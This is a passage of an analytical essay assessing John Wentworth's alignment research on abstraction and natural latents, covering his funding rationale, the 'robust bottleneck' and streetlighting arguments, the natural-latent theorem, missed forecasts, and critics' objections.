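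Hubinger then said he would have supported the grant even if the project hadn't excited him. He argued that researchers who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so that they feel free to pursue ideas others don't find exciting. As further evidence, he mentioned that he, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski were all very positive about Wentworth's work, and that MIRI researchers seemed like good judges of agent foundations.

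Demski's support counts for more than the others' because he had argued with Wentworth at length in 2019 and still thought the work should continue. But all three judges already believed agent foundations was important, so their approval is weak evidence that it was the right field to fund. Tenure also removes a check on the research. Elsewhere in the same report, a manager discussing another independent researcher warned that people who work alone for a long time can drift from a field's real concerns and often lack feedback. Universities usually give tenure after years of reviewed publications, but Wentworth had been working full-time on alignment for less than two years.

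Neither grant was large. In November 2021 Wentworth said that he had received "a few" grants from the fund and would make about $90,000 that year, more than these two grants combined. He also said, citing a fund manager, that successful applicants for alignment grants usually have an application that shows they understand the problem (which was rare), a reference from someone the managers trust, or public writing that shows the same understanding. Wentworth had the last two in 2019, and both were easier for a manager to check than the claim about abstraction.

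### The reasons he gave later

In *How To Get Into Independent Research*, Wentworth told newcomers that justifying a strategy after choosing it doesn't make it any more correct. All that matters is the process that led them to choose it, or to stick to it when they might realistically have changed course. We can apply this rule to his own explanations.

The same guide advises newcomers to begin with two questions: what are the most important problems in alignment, and how will you solve them? The questions are based on a story told by the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask chemists at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. Wentworth hadn't put it this way in 2019, but his August essay gave an answer by placing self-referential maps and the recognition of other map-makers on the "critical path" to a theory of embedded agency.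 The guide also advises people to use knowledge that others in the field lack. He had written that down by October 2019, so it passes his test too.

His disagreement with MIRI also goes back to 2019. That September, he distinguished between designing an ideal agent, which takes only one good design, and describing the agents that exist, which takes a theory that covers all of them. He thought most of MIRI's embedded agency researchers were doing design work. An example was logical induction, which is a major advance for designing agents but probably explains little about bacteria or cats. At the time, he thought both kinds of work were necessary.

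Wentworth was more critical of MIRI in *The Plan* (December 2021), where he wrote that it had been asking "not-quite-the-right-questions, in not-quite-the-right-ways". His main example was *tiling agents*, which make copies of themselves. MIRI had studied them as systems that prove things about their successors. Wentworth thought the natural approach was to treat them as a simple model of evolution, then add small copying errors and compare the results with real organisms. He exempted some of MIRI's researchers from this criticism and still called MIRI the best organisation for this kind of work.

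He also argued that the field was "fundamentally confused" about agency, meaning it didn't know which questions to ask or which details it could ignore. A later reply, *We are confused about agency*, gave about a 65% chance that this was simply wrong. It cited the large literature on agency in economics, statistics, game theory and learning theory, and suggested that someone who studied all of it could probably explain most of the necessary concepts. If so, connecting the existing theories may be more useful to the field than developing a new one.

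### Robust bottlenecks

Wentworth developed his most general argument for working on abstraction over several years. In 2019 he noted that the problem of abstraction appears in several sciences. In *The Plan* he argued that not understanding abstraction blocks progress on many alignment questions, such as whether a neural network contains an agent and whether its concept of a tree matches ours. He reasoned that since it was blocking so many questions he had thought of, it was probably blocking others he hadn't.

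By 2023 he called such a problem a *robust bottleneck*, a subproblem that stands in the way of many different plans. He gave the example of someone in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier from solid materials, before anyone knows how. They can't plan the invention step by step, but they will almost certainly need to make prototypes quickly, measure electric fields and learn which variables cause strange results. Work on these problems will probably look sensible in hindsight, whichever design succeeds.

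He then described three routes on which abstraction would be a bottleneck. Researchers who want to read an AI system's concepts need to know which parts of the network represent them. Researchers who study self-copying agents need to say what makes one thing a copy of another, which he guessed was 80% of that problem. People who think we must first get better at philosophy need to define everyday concepts precisely, which he guessed was 60–80% of philosophy.

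The argument is good when the plans are different, but Wentworth chose the list himself. He discussed several other plans in the same document, including training AI systems on human feedback, fixing problems as they appear and handing alignment research over to AI. He rejected them for other reasons, without showing that each one needs a theory of abstraction. In 2021 he had described a plan in which AI systems imitate humans working on alignment for a very long time, and said he knew of no flaw in it that would probably be fatal. His main doubt was whether machine learning could imitate people accurately enough in time, a problem that a theory of abstraction wouldn't obviously solve. So abstraction is a bottleneck for many of the plans Wentworth favoured, but he didn't show that this is true of nearly all plans.

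Wentworth's plan changed, but abstraction remained its first step. In 2021 his goal was *ambitious value learning*, which means building an AI system that correctly learns human values and optimises for them. By 2023 his goal was to understand a system's internal concepts well enough to find a good target among them and point the system at it.

When Wentworth shifted his goal from value learning to interpretability, he gave priority to a goal he already had. He had asked how to decode a neural network's concepts in 2019, and in 2021 he wrote that if powerful AI were two years away, he would soon switch to applying his work on abstraction to interpretability. In 2022, before the change, he told AXRP that value learning was "not my exclusive target", and that he aimed for it because it made the hard problems difficult to ignore. These earlier statements are evidence against the sceptical view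 that he kept his favourite problem and replaced the reason for working on it.

We would expect this if abstraction were a robust bottleneck, but it isn't strong evidence because the two plans have so much in common. Both require finding human concepts inside a machine or a brain, and a theory of concepts would help with that. Abstraction is also broad enough, by Wentworth's own estimate, to cover a large share of philosophy, so he could probably find it in most plans that involve understanding something. A harder test would be a plan that succeeded or failed for reasons he hadn't anticipated.

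### Looking where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), Wentworth accused most of the field of *streetlighting*, a term from the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He blamed this partly on selection. Suppose Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on an easy problem and produces something anyone can see, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work has made humanity safer. Wentworth added that many newcomers glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to begin, and turn back to something easier without quite noticing. He wanted the field to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who he thought could see where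 to start.

Several readers objected. One reviewer wrote that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was sensible prioritisation, because researchers should prefer problems they can make progress on, and that most of the post was a complaint about other researchers' taste. Another commenter suggested that physicists may do well because they can learn from experiments when they are wrong, an advantage they would lose in alignment theory. A third said Wentworth had left out one cause, which was that MIRI had promoted agent foundations and then more or less declared defeat, convincing many people that the whole approach was doomed. A more favourable reviewer found the account of streetlighting insightful but thought that researchers with good taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

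The streetlight argument can't explain Wentworth's own choice, because it came five years later. It also fits poorly with the reasons he gave in 2019, when he recommended studying real agents partly because a researcher was very likely to make progress and partly because his own background gave him an advantage. Those are good reasons, but they concern the chance of making progress rather than whether that progress would help solve alignment. He also thought it would help, and his evidence for that in August 2019 was the argument of the essay itself.

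## What has the agenda delivered, measured against its promises?

### From abstraction to natural abstraction

In the 2019 essay, the right map depended on the queries someone wanted to answer. This left open whether two agents with different minds and interests would draw similar maps of the same place. Wentworth came to think they often would, because the territory limits which summaries are useful.

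Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, explained this with the example of a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any error in an observer's knowledge of their velocities. If a collision only doubled the error, an error of one part in 10^20 would grow as large as the velocity itself after 67 collisions, and a molecule of ordinary air goes through that many in far less than a millionth of a second. The observer's knowledge of individual molecules very soon becomes useless for prediction. The total energy, the number of particles and the volume of the box are still useful, because collisions don't change them. A human and an alien superintelligence would both come to predict the gas from these numbers.

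The natural abstraction hypothesis is the same claim about concepts in general. If it is true, an AI system should have something close to our concept of a tree, and perhaps to our concept of what we want, and researchers could look for these concepts inside the system. *Convergence of abstractions*, by a group with a related research programme, says that pointing a system at such a concept is "far from a sufficient plan" for safe superintelligence but could be a key stage of one.

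Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, separated the claim that minds converge on similar abstractions from the claim that natural abstractions consist of redundant information, which can be recovered from many different parts of a system. People often conflate the two. Most of Wentworth's mathematics is about redundant information, so it could be right even if minds don't converge.

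An early result was the *Telephone Theorem*. If a line of people passes along a single yes or no, and each person gets it wrong one time in ten, the answer after twenty people is right 50.6% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. In general, when each link in a chain depends only on the one before, the amount of information about the start can never rise. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off, after which the remaining information passes along with almost no loss. Wentworth concluded that anything relevant far away must be approximately conserved, as energy is in the gas.

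### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the agenda's most exact result. A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. A latent Λ is *natural* over two observed parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

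Mediation means that the parts are independent once we know Λ. H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits, so redundancy means that we can work out Λ from either part alone, with an error ε that is zero in the exact case.

Suppose we flip a coin with an unknown bias 1,000 times, in two batches of 500. If the first batch has 350 heads, we expect about 350 in the second, so the batches aren't independent. But if we already know that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first batch doesn't help us predict the second, so the bias mediates between them. The bias is also roughly redundant, because we can estimate it from either batch alone with a typical error of at most √(0.25/500) ≈ 0.02. No finite number of flips gives the bias exactly, and if we round it to make it easier to recover, the batches stay correlated through the digits we dropped.

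The theorem is about two agents, Ann and Ben, who make the same predictions about both batches. Each has a latent that makes the batches independent. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Ann's latent is guaranteed to be calculable from Ben's, whichever latent Ben uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof is short. The two batches are independent once we know Ben's latent, so his latent must contain anything they have in common. That includes Ann's natural latent, because it can be worked out from either batch. For the converse, Ben could use the full record of the first batch as his latent, because once we know that record, nothing left in the first batch can be correlated with the second. He could use the full record of the second batch for the same reason. For Ben's latent to contain Ann's whichever he chooses, Ann's must be a function of each record on its own, which is the redundancy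 condition.

Small errors in the conditions produce only small errors in the translation. Wentworth and Lorell calculated an example with two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin. Knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in the other. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about this.

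The assumptions are fairly demanding. Ann and Ben must agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and many systems have no natural latent. The theorem also doesn't show that Ben has a separate concept of bias. He may have only the raw records from which someone could calculate it. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to keep the natural latent itself, because it is the smallest variable that accounts for the dependence between the parts, but they offer this only as intuition. They have proved that translation between minds is possible under certain conditions, but not that minds converge.

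### The forecasts

In *The Plan* (December 2021), Wentworth gave himself a better than even chance of succeeding before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, which he expected in 10–15 years. He hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions in the first half of 2022, so that engineers could apply them to neural networks while he moved on. He also expected alignment to have a workable paradigm, with a roadmap and tools, in about five years, though he was less sure that anyone else would adopt it.

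The agenda didn't produce the algorithms. A year later Wentworth reported that he and another researcher had each tried to calculate the natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but it "basically did not work". A more limited calculation worked quite well on a small image-generating network. He was slightly more optimistic overall because the theory seemed to be ahead of schedule, but he noted that theory running ahead of practice can be a warning sign. Part of that progress was a proof that the details left over by an abstraction follow a simple kind of probability distribution. The proof was wrong, and Wentworth told Chan and colleagues that he now thought the statement itself was 80% likely to be false.

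Natural latents followed at the end of 2023 and handled approximation much better than the earlier mathematics. Wentworth and Lorell then spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that would change natural latents inside an image-generating network. According to *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), the editor didn't work very well, and they learned so little from the failure that they considered the project "a pretty major mistake". Wentworth explained in the comments that it did about as well as the 2022 experiment, but they had wanted it to do much more, such as move one person's head in a picture. Several weeks of work on fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

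By then Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a paradigm, and put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He and Lorell estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to be on track. But he also thought their results were far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from two people.

A year later, Wentworth wrote that natural latents were arguably the only rigorous foothold anyone had on the core problem, and that their main task was now to find the next foothold, though they didn't know what it would look like.

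The five years end in December 2026, and researchers who can't yet say what their next result will look like don't have a workable paradigm. Few others have joined them. The survey entry *Natural abstractions* estimates that the agenda has between one and ten full-time researchers. One of the newest is Gretta Duleba, who previously managed communications at MIRI and began working with Wentworth full-time in January 2026. Duleba (2026) wrote in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that she had so far done more studying than new research, and that Wentworth had many ideas he had never properly written down. She plans to write them down, which may help others judge the work. These unwritten ideas are also a reason for caution about any verdict based on what he has published.

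### The objections

Chan and colleagues thought the agenda had made real conceptual progress but disagreed with Wentworth's claim that the core theory was 80% finished. One gap is that information theory ignores how hard a calculation is. The output of some easily computed functions contains all the information in the input, yet recovering the input is practically impossible. An AI system's concepts could determine ours in the same way and still be unreadable. Wentworth agreed, and said in 2023 that he was mainly working on this problem. It was still on his list of open problems at the end of 2025.

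Critics also objected that the results depend on how we describe a system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. We can infer from either particle's position which side the other is on, so the two positions contain redundant information. If we instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, the redundancy can disappear. Wentworth answered that physical influences are local, which strongly favours some ways of dividing the world over others. One critic replied that physicists use centres of mass all the time. The 2025 theorem doesn't settle this, because it assumes the two agents already agree on the division.

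Wentworth has a better answer to the complaint that his early theorems applied only at infinite distance. Natural latents work at ordinary distances, with a stated margin of error. A theory of useful concepts has to do this, because a gear's speed matters to someone standing beside it, but information about that speed is lost in noise long before it reaches another galaxy.

But redundancy doesn't explain why minds have the particular concepts they do. A gear's speed and temperature are both redundant, and so is any weighted sum of the two, yet nobody has a word for such a sum. Chan and colleagues pointed out that no theorem ruled out such mixtures or showed that minds converge on the same concepts at all. They also worried that there had been no major experiment almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth replied that he ran experiments to find the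 right answers quickly, not to give others a defensible proof.

Nate Soares of MIRI was harsher. He credited Wentworth with a vision for solving the whole alignment problem, but found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he examined them closely.

In the comments on the 2025 update, one reader argued that Wentworth and Lorell were jumping from a few examples to a general theory, and had lumped together things that linguists separate early on, such as a particular tree and the category "tree". Another compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas. The paper's examples are mostly coins, dice and gases, which gives this objection some force. Wentworth says natural latents can also pick out clusters of similar things, which is closer to a category like "tree", but he doesn't claim to have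 a full account of such concepts.

The reader who raised the point about trees also doubted that human values are natural concepts for an AI system, since love and humour, unlike the energy of a gas, may depend on how human minds are built. Someone replied that a more humanlike AI system would be more likely to have these concepts, but that this wouldn't help us point the system at them. The commenter who had made the comparison with a strong economy doubted that pointing would work at all. Their example was a person whose brain has been edited so that they spend fifty years on a desert island working on one problem in number theory. To solve it, the person must be free to ask which questions are worth pursuing, and will eventually ask why they are working on this problem. A defender of the plan answered that people can easily work out what they would do if they had different goals, which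 suggests that planning and goals are at least partly separate.

I think the doubt about values is the most serious objection to the plan, because the hypothesis could hold for trees and gases but fail for the concepts alignment needs. By 2022, Wentworth had accepted that it is mainly an empirical question which goals an AI system can naturally represent.

### Do trained networks converge?

Experiments on neural networks test the hypothesis more directly than the theorems do, and the results are mixed. Chan and colleagues noted that different image-recognition networks often contain similar circuits, and that researchers can often match the internal representations of separate networks. But some features appear in one network and not in another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found in 2023 that networks trained on a simple algebraic task differed in which representations they learned and in what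 order, even with the same architecture and sequence of data.

Wentworth and Lorell were more confident in 2025. They cited researchers' success in merging separately trained networks, and the work of Huh and colleagues (2024) on the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks are converging on a shared model of reality. They also argued that small children must have picked out most possible meanings before they hear a new word, because they learn it from a handful of examples.

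A sceptic can attribute much of the agreement between networks to their training data, because people took the photographs, wrote the text and chose what was worth recording. A defender of the hypothesis has cited an experiment in which networks still agreed on data unlike their training data, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Shared data doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which only predicts convergence between minds in the same environment, but it makes it hard to tell whether the networks are learning the structure of the world or what people pay attention to.

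A similar doubt applies to Wentworth's own evidence. He asks why nearly every technical diagram, from circuits to software, consists of boxes joined by lines, and suspects that this reflects something general about high-level descriptions. One commenter suggested that people draw such diagrams because they can't keep track of many interactions at once. Nobody draws one to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because it would need a vast number of arrows. If the commenter is right, the diagrams reflect the limits of human memory, and a mind that could track more interactions might use different ones.

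### What happened to the questions of 2019

Progress on Wentworth's six questions about maps has been uneven. He has made the most progress on the question of which queries a much smaller map can answer. By the Telephone Theorem, these include queries about the distant effects of whatever the system conserves. Natural latents partly answer how small a map can be, since a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for everything two parts have in common. The theorem about Ann and Ben gives conditions under which one map can be translated into another, but no practical method.

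Wentworth has made less progress on getting from the map back to the territory. In 2025 he listed generating realistic details from a summary as an unsolved problem, which is close to asking which cities a given street map might represent. How to use several maps together is also mostly unsolved. Sam Eisenstat's *condensation*, a related theory, is about how to store information so that one can answer each question by looking up only the relevant variables. This is close to the 2019 idea of judging a map by the queries it can answer.

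The natural-latent theorem doesn't address self-reference, which Wentworth had called the biggest obstacle to a theory of embedded world-models. It starts from two agents who agree about the probabilities of what they will observe, and it treats those probabilities as fixed. That assumption fails when, for example, a traffic forecast changes the traffic. Wentworth also didn't include self-reference among the bottlenecks he listed in 2025. The theorem covers probabilities but not interventions, so it doesn't supply the causal map he wanted for decision theory. The 2024 update mentions a version of the second law of thermodynamics better suited to embedded agents, but Wentworth and Lorell hadn't yet written it up.

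### Short timelines and AI mathematicians

In *The Plan*, Wentworth wrote that he would change strategy only when AGI was about 18–24 months away. He thought it would take that long, allowing for delays, to put together a solution from whatever people understood at that point. Until then, he expected even partial progress on the theory to be worth more than anything else he could do.

At the end of 2024, Wentworth saw two likely futures. Either AI systems would be able to improve themselves without human help in two to three years, or the excitement about the new reasoning models was overblown and AGI was about ten years away. He leaned towards the second and thought it would probably bring another AI winter, a slump in funding and progress, within a year or so, but this did not happen. On the shorter forecast, self-improvement would arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027, so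 the time to change strategy under the 2021 rule has already passed.

His plan for short timelines has changed, however. In 2021 he meant to switch to interpretability. *The Plan − 2024 Update* says that success on a short timeline would probably require handing much of alignment research to AI, with human understanding as the main bottleneck. In 2025 he added that people would need that understanding to tell real progress from plausible nonsense, so he planned to keep working on foundations until very late. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the rule much weaker, because he would now do the same work whether timelines are long or short.

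AI's progress in mathematics makes the argument easier to test. The 2026 forum post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes amateurs asking AI models for career-making theorems and getting them. In the discussion, one participant asked several researchers, including Wentworth, which open problems in agent foundations still mattered. Another commenter thought many were too hard or too poorly defined. The five-and-ten problem, for example, requires an agent to reason about what would follow from something logically false. Someone has to decide what would count as a good answer to that problem before anyone can prove a theorem about it.

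Some of Wentworth's problems are already precise enough that AI models that can prove research-level theorems should be a great help with them. In May 2025, for example, he advertised a "$500 + $500" bounty on whether a system always has a largest redundant variable that is also, at least approximately, a function of the observations. The models may be less help in finding where to make progress next, since Wentworth doesn't yet know what he would ask them to prove.
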